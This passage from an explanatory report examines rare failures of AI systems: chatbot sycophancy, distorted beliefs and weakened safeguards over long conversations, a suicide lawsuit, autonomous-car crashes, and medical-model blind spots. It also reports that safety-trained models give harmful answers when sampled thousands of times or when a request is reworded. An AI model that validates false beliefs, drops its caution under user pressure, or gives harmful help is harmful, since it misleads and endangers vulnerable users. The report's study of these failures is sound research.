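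Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers checked both steps against human labels. The filter had kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

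The 95% figure from the second check is little evidence that the count of severe cases is right, and those cases matter most here. On a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human rating on everything except the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues also advise against treating their rates as precise. Random error is a smaller concern, because even the rarest category, at 1 in 6,000, implies about 250 conversations in a sample this large.

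The study also has some evidence of harm, or at least of people acting on what Claude told them. The researchers looked for signs such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, or who acted on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. In some of these, users had cancelled subscriptions, confronted people or ended relationships. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never come back to tell the chatbot. But the researchers couldn't confirm that what users reported had happened, or that Claude was the cause. They found no cases of actual value-judgement distortion, though people who have absorbed another's values may not notice.

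Anthropic's study gives some support to the idea that risk is concentrated in a minority of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If potential for harm is a fair stand-in for harm, a conversation about relationships carried at least eight times the risk of one about software. But asking a chatbot for relationship advice is not unusual, and much of this risk lies in questions that a tester could easily think of.

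Sharma and colleagues also recorded four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the chatbot appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe "authority projection", in which the user treats the model as a master or a divine authority, in 1 in 3,900. As each factor became more severe, the potential for distortion and the share of conversations with signs of actual distortion generally rose. Since the same model rated both the user's state and the risk from the same transcript, one judgement may have influenced the other.

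A company can't rely on its users to report these conversations. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values or judgement. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, rated the conversations favourably, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

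OpenAI had added the same kind of signal, user ratings, to GPT-4o's training before the sycophantic update of April 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, would also favor disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model's scores to choose among them. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much. The result is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but it means this part of training did little to remove the problem.

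In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The new Claude models released shortly before may have caused the rise. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or better models may have given users fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, making these conversations a larger share of the sample. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

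### Why long conversations are harder

The chance of a failure grows with the length of a conversation, even if the model doesn't get worse. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being bad, independently of the others, a conversation with 200 answers has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad answer. The developers have also said that their safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

In an August 2025 blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

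This could happen for several reasons. The model's input at each turn includes its own earlier answers, so once it has agreed that the neighbours are spying on the user, it is likely to keep agreeing. Users can also push back until the model gives way. In one group of conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, about false or dangerous medical claims, Claude dropped its caution after users objected. If a conversation is longer than the model can take in at once, an early mention of suicidal thoughts may no longer be in the input. The model may also have had little training on conversations this long.

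Filters that check one message at a time can miss patterns that emerge over time, and Anthropic says this may be true of its current safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges. For example, a user who asks "Should I send this now?" before every message to every family member may have stopped making decisions for themselves.

Anthropic's data partly fit this account. In most groups of conversations with potential for reality distortion, the distortion escalated as the conversation went on. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did, and the user built a more elaborate belief on it. Distortion of value judgements and actions mostly stayed stable, with users returning for the same kind of verdict or script. These findings don't prove that length causes the escalation, because people with elaborate false beliefs may talk for longer. Sharma and colleagues also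 looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed anything that built up over weeks of chats.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because the model was likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable, and that their safety held up better over long conversations than before. This is encouraging, but the announcement didn't specify whether the figure referred to whole conversations or individual answers. Having no failures in 95% of the conversations would be a strong result on a hard test. If instead 95% of individual answers were acceptable, and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 answers would have a 92% chance of containing at least one bad one.

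Developers have tried or proposed several remedies. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks in long sessions and began moving sensitive conversations to safer models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its work on safety systems, told Platformer that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could help the model understand how and why a person is struggling. That seems right, but memory could also carry a false belief from one conversation into the next. Anthropic suggests studying patterns by user instead of by message, which would require it to keep and analyse more of users' private conversations.

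### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide concerns months of conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, including the one he used, and drew him deeper into despair when a trusted person might have urged him to get help (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

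According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They argue that the company could detect dangerous conversations, stop them and send them to human reviewers, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. In an amended complaint, they accuse OpenAI of cutting safety testing short and weakening its self-harm protections to keep users engaged. They also allege that it instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm.

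OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its reply, summarised in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company attributes the harm at least partly to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", and points out that its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide. It also says that Adam told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it, and that people in his life had ignored his requests for help. OpenAI says the complaint quotes selectively from the chat logs, which are under seal. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the reply "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

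"Unforeseeable use" could refer to a class of input or to the course of a single conversation, an ambiguity that applies to rare inputs generally. Conversations about suicide are a small share of traffic, but OpenAI clearly expected some of them, since by October 2025 it was describing its safety measurements for suicide and self-harm as longstanding. A company can know that it will receive a class of input every day and still not foresee how one conversation in that class will develop over several months. Which kind of foreseeability matters in law is for the court to decide.

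In early 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with others alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported 12. Coordination lets one court manage the shared evidence and legal questions, but it doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

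The number of suits has grown since then. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints from two days in October. Eight are from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Lawyers expected another four, from private plaintiffs, to join the coordinated proceeding. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

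One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had led the boy to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. A filter that looks for explicit mentions of self-harm wouldn't flag these words, although the conversations may have contained other warning signs.

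We can't use the number of lawsuits to estimate how often such things happen, because it depends on whether families find the transcripts, hear about earlier cases and get a lawyer to take them on. The suits may eventually provide a detailed record of particular conversations, tested by both sides, which neither company's statistics contain.

### Would the crises have happened anyway?

A common objection is that many people who don't use chatbots also have crises. According to figures Platformer cites from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, and 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. With hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT would receive many messages from people in crisis even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health.

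A rough calculation supports the objection. If each of those young Americans had suicidal thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.24% of the age group would have them in any given week, and more if the thoughts lasted longer or came back. OpenAI's figure was 0.15%. The comparison is loose, because ChatGPT's users are of all ages and from many countries, and OpenAI counted only people who explicitly indicated planning or intent. But OpenAI's figure isn't high enough to suggest that using ChatGPT makes people suicidal. It doesn't rule that out either, since many people in crisis presumably don't tell a chatbot.

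The prevalence figures are not evidence that chatbots cause crises. They do show that large numbers of people in crisis turn to chatbots, and the quality of the answer matters to them whatever caused the crisis. The proper comparison is between what happened to someone after a bad answer and what would have happened after a good one, or without a chatbot. That comparison could also favour the chatbot, since some people may find comfort in it when nobody else is awake, and a count of bad answers leaves them out.

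The causal evidence is better for milder effects. According to Platformer, Stanford researchers asked more than 1,000 volunteers to discuss real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which had been modified to remove their tendency to agree with users. Volunteers who got sycophantic answers felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. This suggests that agreeable answers can change how people see a conflict, but it doesn't show that they can bring on psychosis. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit for psychological or social health.

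A similar trial for suicide or psychosis would have to be enormous. If 1 in 10,000 people would suffer a severe outcome during the trial, and a worse chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could hardly justify deliberately giving one group the worse chatbot. Comparing users before and after a model update would avoid this ethical problem, but the company would have to find out what happened to people after their conversations ended.

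## Unusual road scenes and patients in driving and medicine

Chatbot companies seldom learn what happened to a user after a conversation ended. Crash investigators know more, because an automated car records what its sensors detected and what its software did, and investigators can usually find out who got hurt. They have reconstructed two crashes in enough detail to trace how an unusual road scene led to an injury.

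### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake. The table is based on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

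| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
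| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal, such as following a lane. It could assign that goal to a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost its best evidence that something was moving steadily across the road. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

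The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalking. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so the scene was an edge case mainly because the designers had left it out. The car recorded no sensor or system failures on the trip, and its software did what the engineers had specified. The industry standard ISO 21448 addresses hazards of this kind, which can arise even when a system works as specified.

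At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away and travelling at just under 45 mph. Even within the software's braking limits, it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet, so a correct prediction at that point would have prevented the crash.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act, but it didn't alert the operator during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

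An immediate deceleration of 7 m/s², the most the software allowed, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The time lost to the changing classifications probably mattered more than the one-second delay. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

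That left only the operator to prevent the crash. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also called this kind of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. Human supervisors probably find it harder to stay ready for a failure when failures are rarer.

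After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when braking could lessen an impact but not prevent it.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise crash began with a much rarer event. On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause.

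Exponent found that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi detected the first collision but slowed only slightly before it also hit the pedestrian. Luu explains in *cruise report*, a set of notes on the law firm's findings, that the taxi then stopped, started moving again with the woman stuck underneath, and dragged her 20 feet. She was seriously injured but survived.

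Three errors led to the second movement. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. According to Fox Business, these errors made the car continue instead of making an emergency stop. The law firm's report calls this a "pullover maneuver", according to Smith (2024), a legal scholar who reviewed the report.

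The design was flawed because it let the car move even though the software had lost track of a person it had just hit. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape, but not when someone may be under the car. A developer could hardly have collected many examples of a pedestrian thrown in from the next lane, but didn't need to. A rule that the car stays put after hitting a person, until someone has checked underneath, would cover this scene and many others that nobody has thought of. It would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic unnecessarily, which seems a small drawback.

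California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. According to Cruise, the state's reasons included that the company did not disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. The chief executive resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported.

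### Waymo, school buses and floods

The largest recent record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which was providing over half a million trips a week by May 2026. Its best-documented problem is that its cars have repeatedly driven past school buses showing their stop signals, although Texas law requires drivers to stop. Such scenes make up a small share of driving but occur every school day.

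The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025 after an incident in Georgia. Waymo said it had found a software issue that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then carry on. It updated the software on 17 November and announced a recall in December. This kind of recall combines a formal report of a safety defect with a software update, so the cars can stay on the road. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents after the update. The district documented 19 violations in all, including one in which a student was still in the road.

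An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows that software may not be the whole problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a human remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The software had handled the scene correctly until the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

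In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA is also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

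Unusual conditions have led to other recalls. On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. On faster roads, the software might detect standing water and slow the car without stopping it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). The company tightened its weather restrictions but was still developing a full remedy in mid-May. In 2025 it had recalled 1,212 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road.

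### Safer on average, but with different failures

Waymo claims a far better overall safety record than human drivers, with 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries and 91% fewer that cause serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By May 2026, after 170 million driverless miles, it claimed to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. The size of these differences depends on whether the human drivers in the comparison used similar roads at similar times, and on which minor crashes each side reported, but only a large bias would produce a difference of 80%. Deaths are so much rarer than injuries that a comparison of death rates needs many more miles.

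A fleet could have such a record and still be much worse than human drivers in unusual scenes. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them in an unusual scene. A fleet with 80% fewer crashes in ordinary traffic and ten times as many in unusual scenes would have about 30 over the same distance, 20 in ordinary traffic and 10 in unusual scenes. That is 70% fewer overall, but a third of the remaining crashes would be in unusual scenes, where human drivers do better.

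Crash rates can also miss a dangerous pattern. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that none of the school bus incidents had involved a collision. The incidents therefore did not affect the injury rate, however close a car came to a child. Waymo also claims to be safer than human drivers around school buses. Testing that claim would require data on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus, and how often each drove past it.

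Human drivers make some of the same mistakes. They also drive into floodwater, and five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus in the January incident in Austin were ordinary passenger vehicles. The Cruise crash is the best example of a failure that a human driver would be unlikely to repeat, since most drivers who had just hit someone wouldn't move the car without finding out where that person was.

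A bigger difference is that the cars in a fleet run the same software. Regulators estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the flooding defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. One driver misjudging a flood is little evidence that the next driver will, but every Waymo car could have made the same mistake in the same storm. Shared software also meant that Waymo could put an interim update on all of them by the day of the incident, though the school bus record shows that a fix sent to every car may not work.

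### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A medical model can also perform well on average while failing the patients who most need it. The classic example is collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air gets into the space around the lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist on the team reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it missed had no chest drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain. The results use the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than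 one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Pneumothorax images | Share of pneumothorax images in the test set | AUC | Share of the model's alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | – |

The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease. A drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the problem, so an alarm from the model adds very little. An untreated pneumothorax can kill the patient, but the model performed much worse on these cases, where it might have helped, than its overall AUC of 0.87 suggests.

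Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, in which a model does worse on some unlabelled subgroups within a labelled class. Here the model did worse on patients without a drain, who were a minority in the dataset. But hardly anyone who arrives at an emergency department with a newly collapsed lung has a drain yet, so a hospital that used the model to screen new arrivals would rely on it mainly for the kind of case it handled worst.

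The same study shows that models don't always do worse on small subgroups. In a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the "abnormal" class, but the model's AUC on them was 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall, because hardware is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the class, but the AUC for it was only 0.76. Its visual signs are subtle, and the original labels had missed 40% of cases. In a hip fracture model, sensitivity (the share of fractures it found) was 98% overall but 90% for subtle fractures and 91% for cervical ones, which made up 6% and 13% of the total. The findings suggest that few examples, bad labels, subtle signs and misleading cues can each make a model perform poorly on a subgroup.

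A misleading cue can also be mistaken for a different problem. Earlier research found that models detected pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested whether chest drains, which were more common in one sex, explained the gap. When the researchers balanced the images for chest drains, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant. A hospital that collected more X-rays of the sex with worse results, without checking for drains, might not have fixed the cause.

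### Newer models and rare anatomy

More recent models, called vision-language models, can answer questions about an image in prose. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of them on 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of atypical anatomy. The questions were basic, such as how many kidneys an image shows or which side the heart points to. Three medical students answered the same questions.

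| | Correct on typical anatomy | Correct on atypical anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% |
| Average of the 25 models | 71% | 28% |

This is the most direct evidence here that rarity itself causes errors, because the researchers matched each atypical variant with a typical image and asked the same question about both. The students also did worse on atypical images, but only by 8 percentage points. When the models failed, they mostly gave the answer that would be right for an ordinary body. For patients whose kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" 96% of the time.

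Bigger models did little better on atypical images. In one family, accuracy was 25% for the version with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 26% for the one with 235 billion. Telling the models that the anatomy might be atypical usually raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points, but a large gap remained.

Each variant is rare. A horseshoe kidney affects about 1 person in 500, and a complete mirror-image arrangement of the organs about 1 in 10,000. A wrong count of the kidneys could lead a surgeon to plan the wrong operation, but the study didn't measure how doctors would have used the answers. Companies have since released stronger models, so the current size of the gap is uncertain.

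A model can be just as unreliable on a well-known disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five small open models on seven chest conditions, with 432 positive images for each condition. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs, but Lingshu detected 67%, even though it derives from the same Qwen model. The two failing models wrote confident explanations that described the lungs as fully expanded. They also detected none in a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung.

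The title slightly overstates the result for those two models. Half of the test X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and the models scored 53% and 52% overall, so their average accuracy already indicated a problem. The failure could have been much harder to notice in an ordinary hospital sample, where far fewer X-rays would show the condition.

Kale and Bajwa also found that a simple classifier could recover signs of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) from the failing models' internal states. The models had therefore encoded some information from the image that didn't show up in their answers, and training on more images of collapsed lungs might not be enough to fix this.

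### Hard cases and missed emergencies

Tests of deliberately difficult cases are more realistic but can't isolate rarity. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics. Doctors had selected cases with a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as an easily overlooked second fracture. The systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations, or 21%. The study included no typical cases for comparison and no scores for doctors working under the same conditions, and the researchers have links to a company in the field. The 21% pass rate shouldn't be generalised to all unusual patients.

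All seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, and on one image of a hip they all missed the same second fracture. Someone who checks a diagnosis with another company's chatbot may therefore get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people directly, without a doctor to catch its errors. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to obtain 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the system recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department, a delay that could be fatal.

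The headline figure of 52% comes from 64 responses to only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the system made no such errors in 128 responses. The researchers suggest that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the urgency depends on how the illness is developing. Neither asthma nor diabetes is an exotic disease, so if the researchers are right, the atypical feature was the presentation.

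The test also required the system to choose one of four levels of urgency, which may have affected the result. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), compared this format with free-text answers on the asthma case and argued that it contributed to the measured failures. Other evidence is more favourable. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time and generally recognised emergencies well. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, found that AI tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17% of cases, but no study attributed a serious adverse event to the AI.

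One result from the ChatGPT Health study is harder to explain by the answer format. One description was of a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The system displayed its crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal test results, even though those results didn't make him any safer. A suicidal message with blood test results is presumably less typical than one without, and a developer who tested only messages without them would have concluded that the safeguard worked every time.

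Doctors are a weak standard of comparison for diagnosing rare diseases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* reports that more than 7,000 rare diseases together affect over 300 million people, and that a diagnosis takes on average four to eight years longer than it should. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* tested seven language models on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. The best model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases, while Exomiser, an older specialised program, did so in 35.5%.

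A language model can fail often on hard cases and still do better than a doctor. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, suggested 76% of the useful diagnoses for 67 difficult stomach and bowel cases. Gastroenterologists who could use search engines and other resources suggested 46%. A patient with an unusual disease may benefit from a model that is wrong about most such diseases, as long as a doctor checks its suggestions.

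### What the two fields can count

Driving companies know their exposure, N in the formula for total harm, because they count miles, and crashes appear in public records. But the companies seldom publish how often their cars encounter a particular scene, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate for stopped school buses or flooded roads. Medical researchers can measure the failure rate for a particular group, fₖ, because they choose the test images. But the proportion of unusual cases they include may not match the proportion in practice, and they rarely follow patients to find out who was harmed. Neither field has published enough data to calculate the concentration of harm for any of the groups described here.

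Some of the failures involved inputs that are common where these systems would be used: jaywalking pedestrians, stopped school buses and untreated collapsed lungs. The developers had left jaywalkers out of the design, handled school buses badly and let easier cases, in which the collapsed lung already had a drain, dominate the data. Developers can list such groups in advance and test them separately. Algorithms can also help to find groups that nobody listed. For example, a simple clustering method partly separated the X-rays with drains from those without.

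Fused kidneys and pedestrians thrown into a car's path from the next lane are rare almost everywhere. No developer can collect examples of every rare case, so safety depends more on what the system does when it is unsure, such as staying put or referring the patient to a doctor. Vision-language models don't yet take such precautions reliably by themselves. When Mayer and colleagues let leading models answer "Unsure", the models did so on 3.1% of typical images and only 2.5% of atypical ones.

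## Harmful outputs that appear only occasionally for the same request

Some vision-language models counted two kidneys in patients with one fused kidney 96% of the time, so a tester who asked once would probably have seen the mistake. But asking once would almost certainly miss a failure that appears once in thousands of answers to the same request.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, and the model gives a 99.99% probability to first tokens that begin a refusal and 0.01% to "Sure". About 1 answer in 10,000 will then begin with "Sure". Each later token depends on the text so far, and text that begins by agreeing usually goes on to help, so sampling one unlikely token can change the whole answer. The unlikely token can also come later, such as the number of milligrams in an answer about a medicine.

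The elicitation probability is the probability that a single answer to a fixed query shows a given behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces the idea to research on forecasting failures across many different queries. The formula for harmful events across many requests also applies to repeated answers to one query, if the model and its settings stay the same. A behaviour with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 1% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers. It appears once on average in 10,000 answers, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all and a 26% chance that it appears more than once.

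### Asking 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and sent them without any jailbreaks to five open models that had been through safety training. For each request, they collected one "greedy" answer, generated by always picking the most probable token, and 10,000 answers drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. A model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

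| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the 313 requests, or about 230, when each was sampled 10,000 times. This is not the percentage of answers that were harmful, since a request counts even if the other 9,999 answers were refusals. An ordinary test with one greedy answer per request would have found harmful answers to only 5 requests.

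The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and another fails rarely on many. For example, model A might give harmful answers 10% of the time on 5 out of 100 requests, while model B does so once in 2,000 times on 80 of them. After 10 answers to each request, a tester would have seen harmful answers to about three requests from A and probably none from B. After 10,000 answers to each, the counts would be 5 and about 79. But if users send all the requests equally often, A still produces about 12 times as many harmful answers as B. B is the greater risk only when someone repeats the same request many times, so a developer has to decide which of the two risks to measure.

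These percentages depend heavily on the judge. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 refusal in 10,000 would make 63% of requests look dangerous for a model that never gave a harmful answer. For Olmo, only 17.9% of requests were flagged, so if false alarms were equally likely on every request, the judge wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. Its error rate could be higher on another model's answers. Some fairly mild answers also met the threshold for harm, including one that warned the user that the act was illegal before listing general steps.

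The percentages shouldn't be applied to commercial chatbots, because all five models are small by current standards, none of the tests involved a model that reasons at length before it answers, and commercial chatbots also have filters around the model. However, any system that samples at random can produce rare outputs of this kind.

A vendor could remove the randomness by serving only greedy answers. This would eliminate rare harmful answers to a fixed wording, but any request whose greedy answer is harmful would get that answer every time. Differences in wording would also still matter a great deal.

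### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They asked it for plain paraphrases, not ways around the refusals. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45%.

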